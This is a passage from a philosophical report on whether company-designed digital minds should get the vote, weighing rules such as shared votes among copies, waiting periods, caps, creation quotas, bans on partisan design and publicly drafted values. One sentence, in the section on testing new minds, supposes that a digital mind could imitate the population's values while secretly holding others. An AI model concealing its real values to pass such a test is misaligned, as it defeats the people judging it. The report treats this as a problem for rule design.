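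Emma is a harder case because her company gave her an aversion to examining her values and weakened her ability to change them, so she may fall below the minimum for the second power. Rawls partly answers this by counting the capacity itself rather than its development, which is how his theory includes young children. Emma might then be a person whose development the company has blocked. But Rawls's test would exclude a clever, hard-working mind that a company built without the capacity to revise its values, and the company would have determined that exclusion in advance.

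Howells-Whitaker and Lazar tentatively favour recognising artificial persons as persons while rethinking what humans and artificial persons would owe one another, rather than simply giving them the same rights as humans. One of their reasons is that persons who can split and merge are hard to count, a problem that doesn't arise for Nora. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar also hold that artificial persons would be entitled to full political enfranchisement, so their argument gives little support for denying her a vote altogether.

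Howells-Whitaker and Lazar's argument about work makes exclusion look worse still. They imagine artificial workers who obey the rules of a just society and help produce its wealth. The humans refuse them any share because they aren't conscious, and tell them that nothing they say or do could change this. They say that these are not terms of cooperation, because only someone without a say in the matter could end up with them. Nora could make a similar complaint about the vote. Even if she worked, paid her taxes and obeyed the law, she would have no say because of something someone else did before she existed.

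### Paying for the maker's act

Many legal systems once denied children born outside marriage the right to inherit from their fathers. One defence was that this discouraged people from having children outside marriage. Most people now find the rule unjust, because it punished children for something they could not have prevented. Excluding Nora looks unjust for the same reason. The company decided to make voters who favoured the tax cut, and she had no chance to refuse.

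A defender of exclusion could reply that the law sometimes makes innocent people bear a loss so that wrongdoing isn't rewarded. For example, someone who unknowingly buys a stolen painting may have to return it to the owner. But the buyer could have asked where the painting came from, and can often sue the seller for the money. Nora couldn't investigate her origins before she existed, and money from the company wouldn't give her a say in the laws. Her vote also wasn't taken from another citizen, as the painting was from its owner.

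The comparison does suggest that a state that limits Nora's political power to protect other people owes her something in return. Bostrom and Shulman similarly suggest that early AI systems whose goals turn out to be dangerous may be owed compensation for the restrictions that public safety requires. The case for compensating them is especially strong if the compensation can wait until intense safety measures are no longer necessary. If the limits on Nora's power had a similar justification, the state would also have to lift them once the danger had passed.

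The case for exclusion also depends on whether the state has another way to discourage the company. If it could have fined the company or stopped it from making the 50,000 minds, it can't easily claim that it had to exclude them. Exclusion is easier to defend when the state can't penalize the company because it has moved abroad or gone bankrupt, but the minds are still denied the vote because of what the company did.

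### Workers who can never vote

Excluding digital minds from voting removes one motive for making them, because a company can't gain votes by doing so. But it gives companies that want workers with no political power another motive to make them.

Suppose a country tries to limit companies' political power by denying the vote to every mind whose political preferences a designer chose. A company there rents out 50,000 digital workers, who can vote because their political views are their own. The country plans a referendum on whether the company must pay them. Among the humans, who enjoy the cheap services, 480,000 support the proposal and 520,000 oppose it. If the workers all voted for it, it would pass by 530,000 to 520,000. So before the referendum, the company replaces them with a new generation designed to hold a particular opinion about the colour of the national flag, and shows officials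 the design files. The new workers can't vote, so the proposal fails and the company doesn't have to pay them.

The country could instead exclude only minds that lack the ability to form and revise their own values. The company would then have a reason to weaken that ability. Emma's company does so for safety, but a company that wanted cheap labour could do it for profit. Like coverture, the law would encourage the dependence that lawmakers used to justify exclusion.

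Bostrom and Shulman warn that market demand could enlarge such a group. If employers prefer workers who agree to anything, an unusually compliant mind could copy itself until its copies formed an enormous exploited underclass. Each copy might consent to its work. A company that employed millions of them would have a strong reason to oppose giving them votes.

The vote would not always protect these workers, though. If a company made minds that wanted only what it wanted, they would vote against their own wages. Their votes would increase the company's power, but excluding them would leave them no way to reduce it. The incentive argument is therefore strongest for minds that have interests and opinions of their own. A vote by itself would do little for minds made without any, and the state would need to prevent companies from making such minds.

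### Equal status without an equal vote

Defenders of exclusion can accept everything Bostrom and Shulman say about moral status, because equal moral status does not by itself entail an equal vote. A tourist's life matters as much as a citizen's, but she can't vote in the country she is visiting. A ten-year-old matters as much as an adult and has no vote either.

This is a good reply to an argument that moves directly from ontogeny non-discrimination to the ballot, but the usual reasons for excluding tourists and children don't apply to Nora. The tourist will go home, where she may be able to vote, and the child will grow up. Nora lives permanently under the country's laws, already has an adult's abilities, and will always have been designed. The reply is also weaker against Rawls, because the moral powers he describes are a basis for equal political standing as well as moral concern.

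Defenders of exclusion can also say that the state could protect her interests without giving her a vote. Courts could enforce her contracts, and officials could inspect the data centre where she lives. In *Debatable AI Persons*, Schwitzgebel considers a similar arrangement he calls "patchy rights", meaning full rights in some areas and none in others. He thinks it would be easier to defend withholding the rights to vote and reproduce than the rights to free speech, travel or protection from robbery, assault and murder. If AI persons could reproduce easily and had full voting rights, the political consequences could be huge and unpredictable.

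But Schwitzgebel is discussing AI systems that may not be persons. In one of his examples, people are 15 per cent confident that a system deserves full rights, so treating it as an equal means taking large risks for something that is probably an ordinary artefact. That reason for caution doesn't apply to Nora, who by assumption has moral status and the capacities for politics, so only the argument about numbers remains. Schwitzgebel says that if such systems do deserve full equality, patchy rights would leave them as second-class citizens in a highly oppressive system.

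Protection without a vote also depends on the goodwill of people who have one. Bradley and Saad consider appointing a welfare officer inside Emma's company to defend her interests. They think this may well be necessary to avoid wrongly disenfranchising her but is very far from enough, because she lives under a much wider set of laws and institutions and the company may send copies of her to countries that treat them badly. A government officer would have more authority, but voters could elect a government that abolished the post. Humans who fear becoming a minority among digital minds make the same point about their own legal protections, so they can't consistently tell Nora that such protections should be enough for her.

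If having a say is itself one of Nora's interests, as Bradley and Saad hold, no other protection fully replaces it. A government could pass good laws that give her everything else she needs and still treat her as someone whose opinion about those laws doesn't count.

### One designed mind, then 50,000

Suppose first that Nora is the only designed mind in the country. Her one vote doesn't change the result of the referendum, so no human has a serious complaint about admitting her. The company chose her opinion on the tax, so her vote on it may not fully express her own will, but the tax falls on something she needs to live. Barring her from that vote would deny her a say where she has the most to lose, and barring her from all votes would also deny her a say on schools and foreign policy, where nobody designed her opinions. There is almost no case against including her, and excluding her would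 wrong her.

If the company makes 50,000 designed minds, each has the same claim that Nora had when she was the only one. Making more of them doesn't weaken that claim, just as having nine siblings doesn't weaken a child's claim to schooling. But other voters now have a claim too.

The 50,000 new voters reduce each human's share of the electorate by less than 5 per cent. A few years of high birth rates could do the same, and nobody has a right to be protected from that. The humans' legitimate complaint is that one company reversed a majority by choosing both how many new voters there would be and what they would want. That complaint is against the company, and against the state if it let the company do so, but excluding the 50,000 would put the burden of remedying it on the new voters.

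Bradley and Saad argue that Emma's makers can't justify destroying her as self-defence, because they created her knowing that she might be dangerous. A state that licensed Nora's company would be in a similar position if it later called her vote a threat. But most human voters neither made the 50,000 nor approved their creation, so they could still appeal to self-defence. Bradley and Saad are also sceptical by default of proposals to harm some individuals for the greater good, because people have often committed atrocities against outsiders to benefit their own group. Their scepticism puts the burden of proof on those who favour exclusion, but it doesn't show that the burden could never be met.

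The size of the harm on each side also matters. If the state admits the 50,000, the humans lose on the computing tax but can try to win the next vote, although that will be hard unless some of the digital minds change their views. If it excludes them, 50,000 individuals can never vote on anything. Permanent exclusion seems much too severe a response to one designed opinion. A narrower limit on their combined power over the tax would be easier to defend, especially if the limit was temporary and the company had broken a law against making voters. It would still burden Nora, who is innocent, but less than exclusion would.

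If the company made 5 million minds instead of 50,000 and designed their views on every major question, humans could lose any vote the company had planned for and might have no realistic way to reverse the results. Even someone who thought that excluding designed minds always wronged them could then accept strict limits as the lesser of two wrongs.

Schwitzgebel would rather avoid this choice by not creating AI systems that are debatably persons unless it is truly necessary. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar similarly hold that if artificial persons exist, we can't choose whether to give them the respect they are due, but we can still ask whether to create them. If a state stops the company before it makes the 50,000, it takes away no one's vote. Once they exist, the state has to decide how to divide the burden of the company's choice between them and everyone else.

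## Which rules could admit designed minds without rewarding their makers?

The simplest rule would give each running copy of a digital mind one vote. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) accepts that digital beings with moral standing should probably have political representation, but warns that this rule would give most power to whichever beings copied themselves fastest. Bostrom and Shulman compare the problem to campaign finance. Laws can limit what billionaires and companies spend on political speech while still allowing them to speak, and the freedom to reproduce may need a similar adjustment for beings that are extraordinarily good at reproducing.

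A government could regulate how votes count, how many minds a company makes, or which political preferences the company gives them. No single rule reliably stops Nora's company from getting the tax cut, because each leaves it another way to do so.

### Dividing one vote among copies

Shulman and Bostrom suggest that people who duplicated themselves might have to share their own voting power with the copies. They imagine that humans could have a baby every few minutes by pouring garden waste into a machine. Societies would probably limit how fast people could reproduce, and if such limits would be acceptable for humans, similar ones may be acceptable for digital minds.

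Suppose a man who favours the tax cut makes 50,000 copies of himself and divides his whole vote equally among them, so that each holds 1/50,000 of a vote. Together they cast the one vote he would have cast anyway, so he gains nothing. A participant in *Ideas wanted* described such a rule as conserving voting power. As long as copies keep the politics of their originals, the result changes only when somebody changes their mind. The rule also protects the majority's judgement, because copies that share one opinion count as one voter.

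This rule does not apply well to Nora's company, however, because the company has no vote to share and can vary its minds enough that none duplicates another. Lawmakers could extend the rule to every digital mind by requiring a human voter to register as its creator and give it half a vote. (This extension is hypothetical, and Shulman and Bostrom do not propose it.) But the company could then pay 50,000 opponents of the cut to register one mind each. The votes against the cut would fall from 520,000 to 495,000, the votes for it would rise from 480,000 to 505,000, and it would pass. There would still be only a million votes, but the company would in effect have bought 25,000 of them. A ban on payment might not help much if the company gave the minds away as unusually good household helpers.

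Vote sharing is also hard on the copies. The scientist who duplicates herself in Schwitzgebel's example may disagree with her duplicate about most things after twenty years, but each would still have half a vote. If every mind in a line copied itself once a year, each would have 1/1,024 of a vote after ten years. Someone in *Ideas wanted* objected that if the same rule applied to property and welfare payments, a hundredth of a share might be too little to live on.

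Merging causes a further difficulty. In *Strange Intelligence*, Schwitzgebel (2026) calls beings that can divide and merge at will "fission-fusion monsters" and argues that they are a problem for any ethics of individual rights, which needs stable individuals to count. If votes add up when minds merge, two strangers could become one person with two votes. If a merged mind keeps only one of the shares, two copies with half a vote each would lose half a vote by reuniting.

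Fractional votes could also reflect doubt about whether a system is a person. In *Debatable AI Persons*, Schwitzgebel imagines giving a system that is 15 per cent likely to be a person 15 per cent of a vote. Fifty thousand such systems would have 7,500 votes, and the tax cut would fail by 520,000 to 487,500. But 300,000 systems would have 45,000 votes, and the tax cut would pass by 525,000 to 520,000. Schwitzgebel expects that large numbers could still sway elections. The rule also wouldn't reduce Nora's vote, since the example assumes that she has moral status.

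### Making new voters wait

A waiting period would stop someone from making voters just before an election. Schwitzgebel considers seven years, which he calls a typical wait for immigrants before they can apply for citizenship. Eighteen years, he says, seems excessive for minds that are already adults. But he thinks even a seven-year wait could lead to political chaos after a few election cycles.

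A seven-year wait before new copies can vote delays the growth in voters by seven years but doesn't slow it. Suppose one mind has the vote, and it and all its descendants copy themselves once a year. There will be 128 minds after seven years and 1,024 after ten. With the wait, only the original can vote after seven years, and only eight minds can after ten. But after seventeen years, 1,024 can vote.

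Nora's company would just have to plan ahead. It can't foresee every referendum, but a company that depends on computing can be fairly sure that somebody will eventually want to tax it. If nobody changed their mind in the meantime, its 50,000 voters would still pass the tax cut, but seven years later.

Designed minds might change their views, however, which is a better reason to make them wait. A participant in *Ideas wanted* suggested giving copies the vote only after they had time to diverge from their originals. Nora needed seven pieces of evidence to turn against the tax cut under fair standards and 49 under rigged ones. If she received one piece a year, a seven-year wait would be just long enough under fair standards but 42 years too short if the company had rigged them.

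A maker can also get around the waiting period by changing how fast its minds run. Schwitzgebel imagines AI persons who save money by running their duplicates at a hundredth of normal speed. After seven years, such a duplicate would have had less than 26 days of experience in which to reconsider anything. If the law counted years of experience instead, a mind that ran 1,000 times faster than a human could finish the waiting period in about two and a half days.

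For that fast mind, waiting seven calendar years to vote would feel like waiting 7,000 years. Other minds might not live long enough to vote. Shulman and Bostrom expect economic pressure to erase obsolete minds and replace them with newer ones. If an employer replaced its digital workers every five years, none of them would ever vote.

The state could test minds instead of making them wait. *Ideas wanted* includes a suggestion that copies get votes once they differ from their originals by some percentage, but its proposer immediately rejected it as too easy to hack. Someone else suggested giving new minds votes once they had demonstrably absorbed the values of the rest of the population. Another participant replied that a mind could imitate those values perfectly while secretly holding others. This test would also be unfair to honest dissenters, who would fail it by saying what they thought.

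### Caps, delegates and memories

A cap on digital minds' combined voting power would limit the effect of making more of them. This cap is hypothetical, though some legislatures do fix the number of seats for a particular group. If all digital minds together could count for no more than 10,000 votes, each of the company's 50,000 voters would have a fifth of a vote, and the cut would fail by 520,000 to 490,000.

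However, companies could compete for the capped share. If a rival made 150,000 minds that favoured a higher tax, those minds would hold 7,500 of the 10,000 votes and leave Nora's group with 2,500. Every new batch would also dilute the votes of digital minds who had formed their own opinions and whose makers had done nothing wrong. And caps can outlast the circumstances that led to them. New Zealand created four parliamentary seats for Māori in 1867, and the number stayed at four until the 1990s, however much the Māori population grew.

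A separate cap for each maker would avoid the competition. Under a hypothetical cap of 1,000 votes for all the minds from any one company, Nora's vote would be worth 0.02, and the cut would fail by 520,000 to 481,000. The company could evade the cap by splitting into fifty firms, unless officials treated linked firms as one maker. Even then, the cap would not stop fifty real competitors that all wanted cheap computing.

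Digital minds could instead be represented without having a vote. In the interview *Jeff Sebo on digital minds*, the philosopher distinguishes stakeholders, whose interests a decision should take into account, from participants, who help to make it. Ordinary adult humans are both. Sebo asks how many digital minds would be participants but does not answer. One possible arrangement, which this report bases on his distinction, would give digital minds delegates who could speak in the legislature but not vote.

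This would remove the reward for manufacturing votes, but if the legislature considered how many beings a tax would hurt, a company could still strengthen its case by making more minds that depended on computing. The country would also have to decide who chose the delegates. If the 50,000 elected them, the delegates would probably argue for the company's tax cut. If the government appointed them, they might not argue for anything Nora wanted, and she would still have no say of her own.

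A participant in *Ideas wanted* proposed making the representative a new mind, built from memories contributed by every conscious being. Copying a mind would add little influence, because the copies' memories would be nearly the same and the builders would merge duplicates. But a company could still gain influence by giving its minds different lives. Whoever merged the memories would also be designing the most powerful mind in the country.

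### Limiting how minds are made

Rules on creation have the advantage that they apply before there is anybody to exclude. Shulman and Bostrom mention that prospective parents might have to post a bond large enough to meet their offspring's needs, or that governments might allocate reproductive permits by quota. The bond protects new minds from neglect, but it would not stop a company rich enough to pay it. A quota limits the company's power directly. If, for illustration, no maker could create more than 1,000 minds a year, Nora's company would need fifty years to make 50,000, and by then the earliest would have had decades to develop other views.

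The quota has to apply to makers rather than to each mind separately. Schwitzgebel considers allowing every AI person to duplicate once a year, but at that rate one mind becomes 1,024 in a decade. He suggests that one solution might be to make reproduction as demanding and slow as it is for humans. Under his Policy of Humanlike Design, AI persons would have reproductive lives similar to ours, so that they fit into existing institutions. Two adults might create an infant whose initial settings blended their own, with some variation, and it would mature slowly in their care. If a generation took twenty years and each was twice as large as the last, the population would take about 200 years to grow a thousandfold.

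A childhood could also make a mind more independent. *Designing AI with Rights, Consciousness, Self-Respect, and Freedom* (Schwitzgebel and Garza 2020) compares its sun-diving probe with Second Probe, which grows up with robot parents, goes to a robot school and eventually chooses a career in solar science. By the time it dives into the sun, Second Probe may differ from the original probe only in its memories. Schwitzgebel and Garza still think Second Probe chooses more autonomously, because it had a long time to consider other values and ways of living. Its childhood also lets it answer back while its values are forming, which Nora could not do.

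But humanlike parents need not design their children. Schwitzgebel also imagines a library of successful toddler and adolescent models that parents could choose from. If one company supplied the library, it could give 50,000 children raised in different homes a slight preference for cheap computing. Their parents and schools might weaken that preference, just as human families often fail to pass on their own preferences, but the company would still have influenced all the children.

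Humanlike design would also burden digital minds considerably. They would have to give up quick ways of reproducing that might be natural to them, and Schwitzgebel concedes that they might find the restriction needless. A digital couple who could support a child today might wonder why they had to wait because of human biology.

Limits on creation are only useful if somebody enforces them. A participant in *Ideas wanted* warned that licensing copies could lead to a huge majority of unlicensed minds without rights. If every copy automatically had full rights, a government might instead brutally suppress an underground of illegal copying. Another participant suggested that anyone who made an illegal clone should lose their rights and property to it. In a hypothetical version for companies, a country could give illegally made minds a large share of stock in the company that made them. The participant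 who proposed the original penalty admitted that it would not help against someone who designed a servile mind, since such a mind might hand everything back.

Bostrom and Shulman think societies will need to monitor what happens on any hardware that can house digital minds, including private computers. They suggest that a digital inspector could look at everything, report only whether it had found a crime, and discard its memories of the inspection. If its source code were public, anyone could check how it worked. Encryption might still hide some minds from it. Even if the inspector kept no memories, it would see a mind's private thoughts, which no human voter has to allow.

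### Rules about what goes into a mind

Researchers have urged governments to require more openness about the design of current AI models. A similar, hypothetical rule for digital minds would require the company to give officials and the minds a record of the values it had installed. Nora could read why the company chose her opinion and consider whether she still wanted to keep it, so the rule might help with independence of will. The company would also find it harder to claim that 50,000 citizens had independently agreed with it. But if none of them changed their minds, the cut would still pass by 530,000 to 520,000.

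A ban on partisan design would go further. American government purchasing rules already forbid developers to encode partisan judgements intentionally, and a similar ban for digital minds is another hypothetical rule. The company could obey it by designing needs instead of opinions. If it built minds that used ten times as much computing power as necessary, most of them would oppose the tax for good reasons of their own, and its files would contain nothing about politics. A cautious company might also prevent its minds from forming any political views, as Bradley and Saad imagine happening to Emma. A reasonable ban would therefore have to stop companies from installing partisan views while still letting minds form their own.

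Schwitzgebel and Garza propose a Value-Openness Design Policy, which requires that a humanlike mind have time to explore and perhaps change its values. They argue that a mind that can reflect on its values but never gets the opportunity has received only "a teasing half-gift". They also say that future AI thinkers might become wiser than the people who made them, which is a reason not to hold them to their makers' values.

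The policy would rule out Robo-Jeeves, their example of a butler who endorses whatever political views his owner holds. If his owner irrationally preferred A to B, B to C and C to A, Robo-Jeeves would have to hold the same preferences. A man with 1,000 such butlers would control 1,001 votes, including his own, and could change them all by changing his mind. Robo-Jeeves probably also fails their requirement of self-respect.

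A company could evade value openness by rigging the standards that a mind uses to revise its opinions. An inspector who compared how Nora weighs arguments about different taxes might catch a crude bias but miss a subtle one.

Giving designed minds the freedom to change their values would have drawbacks for humans, who couldn't predict what those values would become. Schwitzgebel and Garza acknowledge that such minds might be less useful and substantially more dangerous, and present their policies as guidelines that allow exceptions. Bostrom and Shulman would rather create minds whose combined preferences do not strongly conflict with those of the existing population. The two aims are partly compatible, since a mind could start with cooperative values and be free to reconsider them, but its maker couldn't guarantee that it would keep them.

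A ban on later editing, a hypothetical rule that Nora's case already assumes, would protect independence from control. If the company could still rewrite her, it could make her favour the tax cut this year and a tax rise the next. The ban would also have to cover the hardware she runs on, because a company that can slow her down or switch her off can threaten her without changing her values. A secret ballot would help against threats, but not against rewriting. But the ban would also stop an engineer from removing a desire that Nora had come to hate. The law could let an independent engineer act at her request, but a company might then design minds that asked for whatever changes it recommended.

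Lawmakers could also require a lottery over political values, with an outside body, not the company, setting the odds. This is a construction too. If the odds matched the human split, about 24,000 of the 50,000 minds would favour the cut and 26,000 would oppose it, and it would fail by about 546,000 to 504,000. Neither the company nor the electorate would gain anything, since the digital voters would mostly repeat the existing division. About half of them would also start life in favour of a higher tax on something they need to survive. If they could revise their values, many might switch to supporting the cut, and the result would no longer follow the odds.

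### Letting the public write the values

Another way to take the choice away from the company is to let many people draft a mind's values together. Anthropic and the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project tried this with a language model in 2023, in an experiment called Collective Constitutional AI. About 1,000 American adults, selected to resemble the wider population in age, gender, income and region, used an online platform to propose rules for a chatbot and vote on one another's suggestions. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers turned the widely supported statements into a constitution and trained a model on it. They trained another model on a constitution that Anthropic's staff had written.

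Roughly half the ideas in the two constitutions overlapped. The model with the public constitution did about as well as the other on tests of language and mathematics, had a similar political leaning, and showed less bias on a test covering nine kinds of social stereotype. Participants had split into two opinion groups, and the researchers left out statements on which the groups disagreed. Rules written this way might therefore offer little guidance on a disputed tax, which would be an advantage if the aim was to avoid building in a preference for one side.

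In a later exercise, reported in August 2025, OpenAI asked more than 1,000 people around the world to judge different answers to sensitive questions, and compared their judgements with its Model Spec. The judgements mostly matched it. Where they differed, OpenAI adopted some of the changes they suggested and rejected others. The public's input therefore affected the models only through the Model Spec, and only so far as OpenAI trained them to follow it.

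Neither exercise shows whether having many authors would make a mind more independent. The hypnotist implanted a loathing of bridges in one resident. If 1,000 townspeople had debated and voted on what he should implant, the loathing would still have come from other people without her knowledge, and it would be no more her own. Nora would be in a similar position if a large assembly had chosen her opinion on the tax.

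Public drafting reduces the power of any one author, but perhaps by less than one would expect from the number of participants. Somebody still has to choose the participants, write the questions, decide how much support a statement needs and train the mind. Nora's company could influence the result at each of these steps. An outside body could run the process instead, though the company would then have a reason to lobby that body.

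The drafters could also use their power for themselves. Suppose a public assembly reflected the human majority and decided that digital minds should oppose the tax cut. All 50,000 would then vote against it, increasing a human majority of 40,000 to a combined majority of 90,000. The public would have done the same thing we object to the company doing. If digital minds were allowed to join the assembly, Nora and the others could instead have the next generation designed to share the opinion they were themselves designed to hold.

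Having many authors might make a designed mind's will more independent if their disagreements survived in the finished mind. A mind that had learned several conflicting traditions would have more material for questioning any one of them, like a child whose teachers contradict her parents. But a process that keeps only what everyone agrees on would remove most of that material. Such a process would do more to stop the drafters from building in a political side than to prepare the mind to choose one.

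### Which rules would work together

The table compares the rules by the problem each one addresses. "Maker's power" means one maker's ability to decide a result by choosing how many voters there will be or what they will want.

| Rule | Origin | Will | Judgement | Control | Maker's power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies share one vote | Published | No effect | Helps with exact copies | No effect | Stops copying, but not varied minds |
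| Seven-year wait | Published | Helps if minds can reconsider | Helps if they diverge | No effect | Delays it |
| Cap for each maker | Construction | No effect | Limits shared errors | No effect | Limits it unless makers split up |
| Delegates without votes | Construction | No effect | Removes shared errors from the count | No effect | Ends the reward in votes |
| Quota for each maker | Construction from a published idea | No effect | Limits shared errors | No effect | Limits it unless makers split up |
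| Humanlike design | Published | Helps through upbringing | Helps if upbringings differ | No effect | Slows it |
| Disclosure | Construction | Helps with reflection | Little effect | No effect | Exposes it |
| Ban on partisan design | Construction | Helps | Helps | No effect | Limits it, but not designed needs |
| Freedom to revise values | Published | Helps if standards are fair | Helps over time | Little effect | Weakens it over time |
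| No later editing | Construction | Little effect | No effect | Helps if it covers hardware | Ends it after creation |
| Lottery over values | Construction | Little effect | Helps | No effect | Ends it if an outsider sets the odds |
| Public drafting | Tried with language models | Little effect | Little effect | No effect | Moves it to the drafters |

In the 50,000-voter example, the best combination of rules begins with a quota for each maker, counting linked companies as one. A ban on partisan design, freedom to revise values and a ban on later editing would protect the minds the company was allowed to make. Disclosure and inspections would help officials enforce these rules. If the quota were 1,000 a year and the company secretly broke the ban on partisan design, it would have at most 1,000 new voters in the first year, and the cut would fail by 520,000 to 481,000. The company would have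 to cheat for 41 years to overcome a human majority of 40,000, which would give officials that long to catch it.

This wouldn't help if the 50,000 already existed. The country could count their votes on the computing tax as no more than 1,000 in total for seven years, while giving each of them a full vote on everything else. The cut would again fail by 520,000 to 481,000. Meanwhile, the minds would be free to reconsider, and the company could make no more voters. After seven years, the minds would have full votes on the tax too. If all of them still favoured the cut, it might pass, and the company would have what it wanted seven years late. A permanent limit would prevent that, but it would leave the minds permanently unequal, even if they had come to hold the opinion for good reasons of their own.

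The temporary limit also works only for referendums, where voters decide single questions. In a general election, Nora casts one vote for a party or candidate, so the country would have to either weaken that whole vote or accept that the company might gain some influence. The quota is therefore more important in general elections.

This arrangement would give Nora only a fiftieth of a vote for seven years on a tax that could affect her survival. Other digital minds would have to accept inspections and limits on reproduction even if they had no interest in the tax. Under the quota alone, Nora would keep her full vote if she was one of the 1,000 minds the company could make that year.
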